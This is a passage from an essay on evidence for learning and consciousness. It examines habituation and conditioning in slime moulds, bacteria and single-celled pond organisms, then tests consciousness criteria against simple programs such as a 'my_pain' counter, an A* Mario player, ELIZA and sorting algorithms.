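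In the model's best fit to the Toulouse data, about two-thirds of the leftover pressure disappears in 45 hours, which roughly matches the recovery after two days. The model reproduced the average crossing times well, along with weaker versions of two other standard features of habituation, such as a faster decline in later rounds of training. It did not produce long-term habituation, so it cannot explain an effect that survives a month of dormancy. In its current form, it also cannot explain why quinine-trained cells still avoided caffeine, because it represents a repellent only as present or absent.

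The model may be wrong about *Physarum*, but it shows that two simple equations are enough to produce a response that declines with repetition and recovers with rest. Anyone who counts habituation as an indicator of consciousness in an animal would have to say what the animal's habituation has that these equations lack.

### Replication and associative learning

Many laboratories have observed *Physarum* building efficient networks, although it does not always find the shortest one. The 2023 study of tube networks also replicated its habituation to quinine, using the Toulouse procedure and four days of training.

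Studies of salt have produced conflicting results. In 2022 Jules Smith-Ferguson and colleagues repeatedly exposed plasmodia to salt and found that they became more likely to avoid it, which is sensitisation. They suggest that their plasmodia accumulated more salt than those of Boussard's team, which were kept on salty food continuously. But Vogel and Dussutour had also used separate daily exposures and found habituation, so the difference in schedule cannot fully explain the conflict. Both results could be correct if a little absorbed salt reduces the aversion and a lot increases it, in which case the direction of the "learning" would depend on the dose.

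Associative learning is a more demanding indicator, and only one published study has reported it in *Physarum*. In 2011 Tomohiro Shirakawa and colleagues repeatedly fed plasmodia in a cool place. *Physarum* normally moves towards warmth, up to about 30°C, but the trained plasmodia moved towards the cool side while untrained ones avoided it. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021) cites this as an example of learned behaviour in a single cell.

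The experiment does not establish that the plasmodia learned an association. The trained plasmodia had spent time in the cold and may simply have habituated to it, as Dussutour has pointed out. Temperature also alters a slime mould's metabolism, its speed and how it takes up chemicals, any of which could change where it goes. Shirakawa's team has accepted that simpler explanations are possible. A better test would include plasmodia that received the same amounts of cold and food, but at different times. If only those that received the two together came to prefer the cold, habituation could not explain the preference.

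Smith-Ferguson's group suspects that other attempts to show associative learning have failed and gone unpublished. They suggest that a slime mould's way of life gives it little use for any learning beyond habituation, but they accept that nobody has thoroughly tested whether it can form associations.

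## Bacteria and other single cells

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too small for the tubes and flows that explain much of a slime mould's behaviour. It still finds food and swims away from some harmful chemicals. Biologists understand this behaviour in more detail than almost any other and have identified the proteins that produce it, so we can count the parts involved in what might be called its "memory" or "preference". They know less about larger single-celled pond organisms such as *Stentor* and *Paramecium*, and still disagree about how much these can learn.

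### How a bacterium steers

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments, each with its own motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" that lasts about a second. When a motor switches to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, largely random direction.

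The cell cannot aim at food and can only delay its next tumble when conditions are improving. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell tends to get closer to the food, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria detect improving conditions by comparing the present with the recent past. They quickly mixed bacteria into a solution with more of a chemical that attracts them. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so the cells could not have detected a difference between their front and back, yet they swam smoothly for a while, as they do when moving towards food. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found that the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

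The signal passes from the receptors to the motors as follows:

1. Thousands of receptors sit in clusters, mostly at the ends of the cell. An active receptor switches on an enzyme, CheA, which supplies phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
2. CheY carrying phosphate diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
3. An attractant such as the amino acid aspartate makes the receptor it binds to less active. Neighbouring receptors influence one another, so a little aspartate can quieten many of them.
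4. CheY now receives less phosphate, while another protein, CheZ, keeps removing what it has. Within a fraction of a second, the cell tumbles less often.

Repellents make the receptors more active and so have the opposite effect.

### A memory of a few seconds

With only these steps, a cell in a rich patch would tumble less for as long as it stayed there, and could not detect whether conditions were still improving. Two slower enzymes correct this: CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, so they can cancel the effect of an attractant. Because their number changes slowly, it reflects conditions a few seconds earlier.

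After a change in concentration, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier level even if the new concentration persists. Biologists call this perfect adaptation, and early models could explain it only by assuming finely tuned reaction rates. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler found a simpler explanation. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. If *m* is the average number of methyl groups per receptor and *A* the fraction of receptors that are active, then

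$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k_R - k_B A = k_B\,(A^{*} - A), \qquad A^{*} = \frac{k_R}{k_B}$$

Here *k<sub>R</sub>* is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, *k<sub>B</sub>* is the rate at which CheB removes them from an active receptor, and *A\** is the activity at which the two balance. The concentration of attractant does not appear in *A\**, so the cell settles at the same activity whatever the concentration. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised this as a standard method in engineering. Its name comes from the other way of writing the equation:

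$$m(t) = m(0) + k_B\int_0^t (A^{*} - A)\,ds$$

The methyl groups add up every past difference between the actual activity and the balance point. A car's cruise control can work the same way, opening the throttle further as long as the car is below its set speed.

In an example with invented numbers, CheR adds 0.3 methyl groups per receptor per second, and CheB removes one per second from each active receptor. The two rates balance when 30% of receptors are active. Each methyl group raises activity by 20 percentage points, and each doubling of the attractant lowers it by 10. The attractant then doubles and stays at the new level.

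| Time | Attractant | Active receptors | Methyl groups per receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 unit | 30% | 2.00 |
| Just after it | 2 units | 20% | 2.00 |
| 5 seconds | 2 units | 26.3% | 2.32 |
| 10 seconds | 2 units | 28.6% | 2.43 |
| 20 seconds | 2 units | 29.8% | 2.49 |
| Much later | 2 units | 30% | 2.50 |

Just after the attractant doubles, CheR still adds 0.3 methyl groups per second but CheB removes only 0.2, so methylation rises until activity returns to 30%. The cell then tumbles as often as it did before, but each receptor carries half a methyl group more on average, which is the cell's record of the doubling. If the attractant fell back to one unit, activity would jump to 40% and the cell would tumble more often.

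Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this explanation in 1999 by changing the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. The cells' usual tumbling rates and adaptation times varied widely, but the cells still returned accurately to their own usual rates, as the equation predicts. In the example, doubling CheR would move the balance point to 60%, and the cell would return to 60% after any step.

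In the example, going from 1 unit to 2 has the same effect as going from 100 to 200. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that real *E. coli* also responds to proportional changes, and so follows the Weber–Fechner law. Psychologists first proposed this law for human judgements of things like weight and brightness. According to *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, an MIT lecture, the cell can respond to attractants over a hundred-thousandfold range of concentration. Since a handful of proteins can reproduce a law of human perception, the fact that an animal follows the same law is little evidence that it consciously perceives anything.

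### What the circuit can do with six proteins

Besides receptors and motors, the circuit needs only the five proteins described above and a sixth that links the receptors to CheA. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) point out in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have several versions of these proteins and more complicated pathways. Several mental words can seem to fit even the simple version.

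| Word | What the cell does | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Its receptors change activity when a chemical binds | Receptors, CheA |
| Memory | Its methyl groups record recent conditions | CheR, CheB |
| Preference | It tumbles less as an attractant increases | Receptors, CheA, CheY |
| Avoiding harm | It tumbles more as a repellent increases | Receptors, CheA, CheY |

"Sensing" and "memory" are accurate here, since the cell detects chemicals and stores information that affects what it does next. "Preference" is more misleading, because the cell follows the signal from its receptors whether or not the chemical benefits it. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it.

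Adler and Wung-Wai Tso found in 1974 that some harmful chemicals do not repel *E. coli*, while others repel it at concentrations too low to hurt it. Avoiding harmful chemicals counts as nociception on a loose definition, but nothing in the chemotaxis circuit detects damage to the cell. Chemotaxis gives no reason to expect a bacterium to respond to an injury it already has, as an animal does when it guards a wound.

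Tso and Adler also presented an attractant and a repellent together, and the bacteria responded to whichever was at the more effective concentration. *E. coli* weighs the two on a common scale, the amount of CheY carrying phosphate, which attractants lower and repellents raise. The slime mould makes a similar trade-off between food and light, but what common scale it uses is still conjecture.

Knowing the mechanism does not prove that the bacterium feels nothing, since brains have mechanisms too. But anyone who treats a crab's trade-off as evidence of feeling needs to identify a feature of that trade-off that six proteins could not produce.

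### Anticipation that evolution learned

When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first becomes warmer and later runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in *Science* in 2008 that warmth alone changes the activity of many of its genes much as a lack of oxygen does. The cell starts turning down genes for using oxygen while it still has plenty. The researchers then grew bacteria in an artificial environment where warmth came before a rise in oxygen. Over many generations, the link between warmth and the low-oxygen response weakened.

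In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar case in *E. coli*, which usually encounters the sugar lactose before maltose, another sugar, in the gut. Lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on those for lactose. Lactose had a much weaker effect on the maltose genes in bacteria whose ancestors had grown for generations on lactose with no maltose to follow.

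In both cases one event serves as a signal for another, as in Pavlovian learning. But a bacterium inherits the link, so it doesn't need to experience the two events together. When the environment changes, the link weakens over generations because mutants without it leave more descendants. The population has in a sense learned, though no individual cell has. To show that an animal has learned to anticipate something, a researcher therefore has to show that the anticipation depends on that animal's own past.

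A bacterium's past can also affect how it responds to change. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (June 2026) announced a study that tracked individual *E. coli* cells as their surroundings alternated between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor. Cells with a history of rapid changes adapted better than cells from more stable conditions. This can fairly be called memory, but proteins left over from earlier conditions might be enough to explain it. The result does not show that a cell has learned that one event predicts another.

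### Electrical signals in biofilms

Many bacteria live in biofilms, dense colonies embedded in slime they produce. In 2015 Arthur Prindle, Gürol Süel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* sends electrical signals through its biofilms. It uses potassium channels, a type of protein that neurons also need for their impulses.

The signal starts when cells in the middle of the colony run short of the nutrient glutamate. They release potassium through channels in their membranes, which changes the voltage across their neighbours' membranes. This makes it harder for the neighbours to take up glutamate, so they open their channels too. When the wave reaches the edge, the cells there consume less and more food gets through to the middle. Deleting the gene for the channel disrupted the wave. In 2017 Süel's laboratory found that two biofilms sharing a food supply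 can pulse in step, and that when food is scarce they switch to pulsing alternately, so each feeds while the other pauses.

Bacteria can therefore communicate electrically over long distances, synchronise their activity and show a form of turn-taking. As with the synchronised firing in the colon, these abilities have an obvious use that requires no experience. The bacterial waves are far slower than nerve impulses, and the known ones mainly spread the effects of a food shortage. Anyone who counts electrical signalling as an indicator of consciousness would have to specify what the signals must do as well as how cells transmit them.

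### Habituation in *Stentor*

More than a century ago, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would ascribe pleasure, pain and hunger to it as they do to a dog. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, quotes the remark and thinks later research on single cells has strengthened this impression. Some writers go further and hold that all cells are sentient.

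Jennings repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to surfaces in ponds. The cell bent away, then reversed the beating of its hair-like cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, recount how experts dismissed this work after other researchers failed to reproduce it with a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment with *S. roeseli* and confirmed the sequence. They distinguished this behaviour from habituation and conditioning, and found that the choice between contracting and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss.

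The best evidence that *Stentor* learns comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, which contracts into a ball when something taps its dish. It cannot feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless taps, and after enough of them it stops contracting. A stronger tap still makes it contract, so it is not simply exhausted.

Cells that have habituated to one series of taps habituate faster to a second series after a rest. This may reflect a memory that outlasts the habituation, or the cells might still have been partly habituated when the second series began. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a Harvard study, tested this with 100 cells in each of 12 conditions. Each cell received 60 taps, rested for one to five hours, and then received another 60 taps.

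The researchers compared how fast cells learned in the two series when they were at the same level of responsiveness. If the second series simply continued the first, cells at the same level should have learned equally fast in both. They did not, so partial recovery cannot fully explain the difference. One of the study's reviewers had suspected that it did, but changed their mind after seeing the data.

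The results suggest a chain of "leaky integrators", in which a store that fades quickly feeds one that fades slowly. The chemotaxis circuit is similar, but it behaves like an integrator with no leak. Habituation in *Stentor* is more complex than a simple decline, but researchers can describe it with a few copies of one basic component.

*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that blocking the production of new proteins made the cells habituate faster, the opposite of what such drugs do in animals. The evidence suggests that habituation involves calcium signals and phosphate groups on the receptors. UC San Francisco's *No Brain Required* (2026) compares this machinery to what human neurons use. The comparison concerns the cell's parts, which neurons may well have inherited from single-celled ancestors that used them for other purposes.

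### The dispute over *Paramecium*

Habituation involves only one stimulus, and researchers have disputed since the early twentieth century whether a single cell can learn to associate one event with another. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested this in *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture for 15 seconds and coated it with bacteria on every third trial. More and more cells clung to the wire, and they still did so when she lowered a clean one at the end. Cells that had been exposed only to a clean wire did not. Gelber later reported that the effect lasted at least three hours when the gaps between training trials were long, but not when they were short.

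The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the wire leaves bacteria behind, so the cells may gather there for food without having learned anything about the wire. Gelber replied that she stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously just before the final test.

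Gershman and colleagues think the stirring may have destroyed real learning. If bacteria are suddenly everywhere, the wire no longer predicts food, and animals too stop responding to a signal when food becomes just as common without it. This is possible, but experimenters usually break such a link over many trials, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once. Gelber had also reported that trained cells ignored the wire in the dark, which suggested that they recognised it by sight. But according to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, Katz and Deterline reproduced her effect with the whole experiment in the dark, which is harder for Gershman and colleagues to answer. They still find Gelber's evidence convincing, but leftover food seems at least as good an explanation.

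Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the problem by using no food. They exposed a single *Paramecium caudatum* to a vibration and followed it with an electric shock, which makes the cell jerk backwards. The cells increasingly jerked at the vibration, before the shock. Other cells received the vibrations and shocks at separate times and showed no lasting increase. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* adds that the response lasted at least 24 hours and faded when the shocks stopped, and that the cells seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one.

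This is the strongest of the older experiments because, if shock alone caused the response, the separate shocks should have made the control cells more reactive too. But *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* concludes that the study did not rule out sensitisation, and other attempts with shock or heat have failed.

A change in how a cell moves can easily be mistaken for learning. *Paramecium* escapes from a narrow tube faster with practice, as if it had learned the way out. But when Hinkle and Wood tried the task with *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam downwards more and more even when the exit was at the top.

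### New claims of association

In 2026, Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave the cells a weak tap, which normally makes few of them contract, and a strong tap a second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to stretch out again. Over repeated pairs, the number of cells that contracted at the weak tap rose and then fell. According to Rambler's Russian news report *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, Gershman says that weak taps alone do not produce this rise.

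The comparison with weak taps alone cannot separate association from sensitisation, because strong taps might make the cells more responsive to any tap. A better comparison would be with cells that received the same number of strong taps at times unrelated to the weak ones. The later decline also resembles that in Grau and Joynes's spinal rats, whose apparent conditioning faded with further trials and probably reflected changes in habituation. Something similar could be happening in *Stentor*.

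Amoebae may also form associations. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) exposed *Amoeba proteus* to an electric field. The cells normally move towards the negative side, but the researchers placed an attractive peptide on the positive side. Afterwards, most of the cells moved towards the positive side even without the peptide, and did so for 44 minutes on average. Either stimulus alone could produce the same movement if it lastingly changed how the cells respond to electric fields, so the evidence for association depends heavily on showing that neither does.

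Failures to reproduce old results also leave open whether single cells can learn by association. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that researchers in 2026 could not condition flatworms, which have brains, with historical or modern methods. A failed experiment may have used the wrong signals. McGivernLab's *Events* announced a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh whose organisers consider it unresolved whether methods designed for animals can be applied directly to microorganisms. For now, habituation in single cells is well established, while learning by association is plausible but unproven.

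### Spaced training in kidney cells

People remember more if they spread their study over several sessions than if they cram. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues reported a similar effect in human cells growing in a dish, including a line from kidney tissue. They had given the cells a gene that produces light when a pathway involved in memory becomes active. In place of study sessions, the cells received pulses of chemicals that activate this pathway. Four three-minute pulses with ten-minute gaps switched the gene on more strongly, and for longer, than a single twelve-minute pulse. The difference disappeared when the researchers blocked either of two proteins, ERK and CREB, which neurons also use to form long-term memories.

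*Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* uses this result to support the theory that consciousness grows out of cellular memory. The support is limited, because the cells responded to the spacing of the pulses but did not learn what any pulse predicted, and the light was a readout that the researchers had built in. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes small gene circuits that could produce habituation, sensitisation and the spacing effect. Animals may therefore remember spaced lessons better because of chemistry that also occurs in their kidney cells.

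## Short programs with pain signals, goals and self-monitoring

Anyone who reads the code of a short computer program can follow every step, whereas biologists needed decades to identify the proteins that steer a bacterium. Muehlhauser used short programs to test the wording of researchers' and philosophers' criteria for consciousness, because code is precise and terms such as "goal" and "self-modelling" can mean many things. If a simple program meets an indicator as stated, either the program might be conscious or the indicator needs a stricter definition. His approach generalises a 2007 argument by Herzog and colleagues about very small networks that meet the criteria of theories of consciousness.

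### A variable called my_pain

Muehlhauser's simplest example, in the programming language Python, amounts to this:

```
my_pain = 0
while True:
    my_pain += 1
    print("My current pain level is", my_pain)
```

Muehlhauser describes a program that stores the number 0 under the name my_pain, then repeatedly adds 1 and prints a sentence with the new total until someone stops it or the computer runs out of memory. He is confident that it feels nothing. He then renames the variable my_pleasure, and after that flibbertygibbets. Apart from the printed sentence, the computer carries out the same instructions each time, since the names are only there for human readers. If the first version suffered and the second felt pleasure, the difference would have to come from a few English words that the computer does not understand.

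The variable my_pain only supplies a number for the printed sentence, and nobody has claimed that this program has feelings. Programmers often call a variable "reward" or "belief", including in much larger programs, but the name is no evidence that the variable works like a reward or a belief in an animal. If a program did feel pain, renaming its variables would not relieve it, so the evidence has to come from what the variables do.

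The printed sentence is no better as evidence of pain. When a man says his knee hurts, the state that makes him say so usually also makes him limp, and without that state he would probably have said something else. The program prints its sentence because a programmer typed it, and would print it whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of one.

### A Mario player that plans its route

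Muehlhauser's next example is a program that plays a Mario video game. In a recording, Mario dodges bullets, jumps over pits and kills some enemies with fireballs. He stomps on the heads of others but not on those with spiky shells. A viewer would naturally describe him as wanting to reach the end of the level and being afraid of the spikes.

The program chooses his moves with A* search, a standard method for finding the best route to a goal. It keeps a list of partial routes and gives each one a score:

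$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g(n)* is the length of the route so far, for example in seconds, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the length still to come. The program always extends the route with the lowest score. Suppose one route has taken 4 seconds with an estimated 6 to go, and another has taken 7 with an estimated 2 to go. The program extends the second, because 9 is less than 10. If that route ends in a pit, the program drops it and extends the first. As long as the estimates are never too high, the first complete route to have the lowest score is the fastest one.

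The Mario player therefore pursues a goal, avoids harm before it happens and finds another way when one is blocked. Pflüger's contemporaries treated that last ability as an indicator of consciousness in the headless frog. The program also compares routes before taking them, which the slime mould in its maze does not seem to do. Anyone who dismisses the slime mould because it doesn't compare routes in advance has to accept that the Mario player meets that criterion.

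The algorithm removes an entry from a list, and this looks like fear of the spikes. Muehlhauser expects that people who study the algorithm will agree with him that it has no experiences. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but the algorithm does show that a very simple procedure can pursue a goal flexibly.

### Adding indicators to MESH: Hero

Muehlhauser then makes a program more animal-like one feature at a time. He uses the puzzle game MESH: Hero, in which the player moves a character, the Hero, across a grid of tiles to an exit, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. Each time the Hero moves one tile, everything else in the game advances one step.

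One of the original enemies, the Worm, already seems to have a goal. At each step the program compares the Worm's coordinates with the Hero's and moves the Worm one tile closer, or to one side if something is in the way. The easiest way to predict the Worm's moves is to assume that it wants to reach the Hero. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". It works well for the Worm, even though the Worm's "desire" consists of comparing two pairs of numbers.

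Muehlhauser imagines six additions to the Hero, all of which a competent programmer could write:

1. **Planning.** The Hero now moves by itself. It searches through possible sequences of moves, including which keys to pick up and how each Worm would respond, until it finds one that reaches the exit. This is goal-directed planning.
2. **Partial view.** The Hero has information only about objects in its direct line of sight. If it can't find a route, it explores and stores what it encounters until it can. It arguably has a memory and a representation of its surroundings, which the gut seems to lack.
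3. **Contact-sensing pixels.** Objects now glide at one pixel per millisecond across tiles 1,000 pixels wide. Every millisecond, the Hero checks an outer layer ten pixels deep for overlap with other objects. It now has something like skin and a sense of touch.
4. **Withdrawal reflex.** One in a hundred of the skin pixels becomes a "nociceptor". When another object touches one, the Hero moves away at twice its normal speed, unless something blocks its path. Any deeper contact kills it. This meets a simple definition of nociception.
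5. **Health variable.** A number called SelfHealth starts at 1,000. Each contact with the skin subtracts 1, each deeper contact subtracts 5, and the Hero dies at zero. The program now monitors its own condition.
6. **Brain.** Each nociceptor now releases a signal, which travels at ten pixels per millisecond to a block of 50 by 50 pixels in the Hero's head. The Brain object starts the reflex only when the signal arrives. Injury signals therefore go to a brain for central processing, a common indicator of pain in animals.

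Muehlhauser does not think the Hero is conscious even after the sixth addition. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, however, leaves open whether relatively simple parts of a program deserve a large amount of moral weight or only a trivial amount.

Two of the additions do less than their names suggest. In Muehlhauser's description, SelfHealth has no effect until it reaches zero, so for most of the game it is much like my_pain. The Brain object only receives a signal and starts the same reflex as before, after a delay of 50 milliseconds if the signal comes from 500 pixels away. When biologists cite central processing as evidence of pain, they presumably mean that a brain combines the signal with other information. In that case, the indicator is this combining rather than the signal's route.

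It would be easy to make SelfHealth matter more. A programmer could have the Hero choose the route with the lowest value of

$$\text{cost} = \text{moves} + k \times \text{health lost}$$

where *k* is how many moves the Hero will make to save a point of health. Take a safe route of ten moves and a shortcut of four moves that costs two points. If *k* is 2, the shortcut scores 8 and the Hero takes it. If *k* is 4, the shortcut scores 12 and the Hero goes the long way round. The programmer could also make *k* rise as SelfHealth falls, so that an injured Hero becomes more cautious. The Hero would then trade benefit against harm and adjust the trade to its own condition, which researchers treat as an indicator of sentience in crabs and fish. It would take a line or two of code.

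### The comparison with fish

Muehlhauser compares the finished Hero with the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used in 2010 to argue that fish are conscious. Her criteria include nociceptors, the transmission of their signals to a brain, mental representations and rudimentary self-modelling. The Hero seems to meet several of them. Muehlhauser guesses that Braithwaite would still agree that it isn't conscious, and asks which program would meet her criteria if this one does not.

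This does not refute Braithwaite's argument. In a note in Coefficient Giving's edition of the report, he concedes that it is easy to find details of her account that the program does not satisfy. The same features can also be better evidence in a fish, which shares our ancestry and has a brain made of neurons. But then the ancestry and the neurons are part of the evidence, and the list of features is not enough on its own. Scientific American's *Do Fish Suffer?* quotes Braithwaite asking whether we would have to consider the welfare of crustaceans and slugs next.

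Philosophers' criteria are open to the same challenge. Peter Carruthers argues that knowing or believing that its desires are frustrated can harm a being, even if it feels nothing about it. Some programs have a "belief-desire-intention" design, which stores each of the three separately. A Hero of this type could have a desire to reach the exit and could store the belief that this desire was frustrated after a Worm blocked its way. Muehlhauser guesses that Carruthers would not count this as harm, but asks what a real belief has that the stored one lacks. Part of the answer must be that calling an entry a "belief" doesn't prove it is one, any more than calling a number "pain" proves it is pain. Carruthers would still need to specify what the entry would have to do to count as a real belief.

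### Where Muehlhauser's confidence weakens

Muehlhauser continued adding features in his head and usually still thought that the program felt nothing. He began to worry in two situations.

One was when the program became too complicated for him to trace. For example, a large neural network might control the Hero after learning from millions of games, with only raw pixels as input. He does not worry about every such program, but he might worry about one that he could not trace and that also behaved in sophisticated ways that matched conscious human behaviour.

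In the other case, a program's workings seemed to account for the details of his own experience, and he worried because he could trace what the program was doing. He had a rough sketch of such a program in mind, but he called the conclusion very speculative and gave it little weight.

The worry about tracing concerns what an observer knows. A programmer who loses track of what a program is doing has one less reason to be sure that it isn't conscious, but this doesn't make the program conscious. People who study animals are nearly always in this position, since neuroscientists don't yet know which algorithms brains use. His other worry implies that fully understanding a program does not by itself rule out experience, so if the Hero feels nothing, that must be because of what its code does rather than because someone can read it.

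### ELIZA and the effect of an explanation

Half a century earlier, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described the effect of reading the code. He wrote in *ELIZA* (1966) that a program can dazzle even an experienced observer until someone explains it in plain language. The observer then thinks, "I could have written that", and stops calling the program intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped to bring about this change of mind about ELIZA. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* dates the program to between 1964 and 1966. Researchers have since used ELIZA as a test case for a statistical model of consciousness.

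People typed to ELIZA as if to a psychotherapist, and it replied by rearranging their words:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries to fit the sentence to a template for that keyword. "It seems that you hate me" fits the template of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
3. It puts the pieces into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".
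4. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the person typed earlier.

ELIZA's keyword ranks make it seem perceptive. "Everybody" ranks above "I", so the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" produces a question about who in particular the person is thinking of. The program also reuses earlier remarks, which makes it seem to remember and to have insight. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions at the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had stored a rearranged copy of her earlier sentence because it contained "my", and it printed the copy when it had no keyword to respond to.

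Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum thought they read most of the understanding into its replies. If a psychiatrist answers a remark about a long boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. The role of therapist therefore let a program with almost no knowledge seem wise. People do something similar when they attribute a desire to the Worm, but a conversation gives them many more chances to do it.

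ELIZA's rules did, however, loosely model part of the world. Weizenbaum pointed out that the rule for "everybody" depends on the hypothesis that someone who complains about everybody usually has a specific person or event in mind. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that the level of understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines can have absolute understanding. ELIZA may have understood enough to keep someone talking, but that is very weak evidence of experience, because the steps above account for its replies.

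### Sorting algorithms that seem to wait for a reward

Someone who can read a program's code may still fail to predict what the program will do. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, which are short programs that put a list in order. Computer scientists have studied these algorithms for decades, and the algorithms have no room for an undiscovered mechanism. The researchers define "intelligence" as the ability to reach a goal despite obstacles, and they deliberately leave consciousness aside. But one of the abilities they report would probably count as an indicator of consciousness if an animal had it.

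In bubble sort, the program swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order until the list is sorted. Normally one central procedure does this. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which each number, or "cell", follows its own rule. They then "froze" up to three cells, so that these no longer moved when their rule required it. The versions without central control left fewer errors in the list than the usual ones. In the bubble sort without central control, a single frozen cell that others could still push aside caused no errors on average.

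The researchers also measured how many cells were in the right order relative to the cell before them. This number sometimes fell before rising further, which they called delayed gratification and scored as

$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{fall}}{\text{fall}}$$

A fall of 4 percentage points followed by a rise of 6 points gives a score of 0.5. The average score for the new version of bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. The average for insertion sort, another standard method, rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort, a third method, showed no clear trend. Because two of the three methods scored higher with more frozen cells, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the backtracking was a response to obstacles rather than random wandering.

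A critic could object to the measure. Ordinary bubble sort shows the same pattern with four numbers and no obstacle:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in the right order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 1 3 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

By the researchers' measure, the first swap moves the list further from the goal. But it puts the 4 and the 1 in the right order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. If we instead count the pairs in the wrong order, every swap improves the list, because bubble sort and insertion sort only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. Frozen cells may change the sequence of swaps, and so the size of the dips in the researchers' measure, but by the pair count the two methods with a trend never move away from the goal.

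The sorting program does not give up anything available to it, unlike a child who leaves one sweet uneaten to get two later. Zhang and colleagues also note that its rules include no step for checking whether the sorting is progressing, so the program has no information about the dip the researchers observed.

The researchers also mixed cells that followed different rules. Partway through sorting, cells with the same rule tended to cluster, although no rule referred to another cell's type. In a mix of bubble sort and selection sort, the proportion of neighbours of the same type rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. As a control, the researchers gave different labels to cells that all followed the same rule, and the proportion still peaked at 0.65. Most of the clustering therefore occurs even when the cells' rules don't differ. The researchers suggest that the rest arises because cells with a more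 efficient rule reach their places sooner, and further tests with repeated numbers fit this explanation.

In the March 2026 forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objected that giving each number its own rule creates a different system from the original algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The criticism of the clustering result is fair, but the dips also occurred in the ordinary, centrally controlled versions.

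Zhang and colleagues accept that there is "no magic" in the program, since everything it does follows from its rules. They argue that researchers should test even simple systems for abilities that nobody designed. That is good advice, but if researchers can find "delayed gratification" in four numbers, they also need to check that an ability does not depend on how they chose to measure it.

### The reply that programs only simulate

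People often reply that such programs only simulate planning, injury and similar processes. They argue that a simulated injury need not hurt anyone, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

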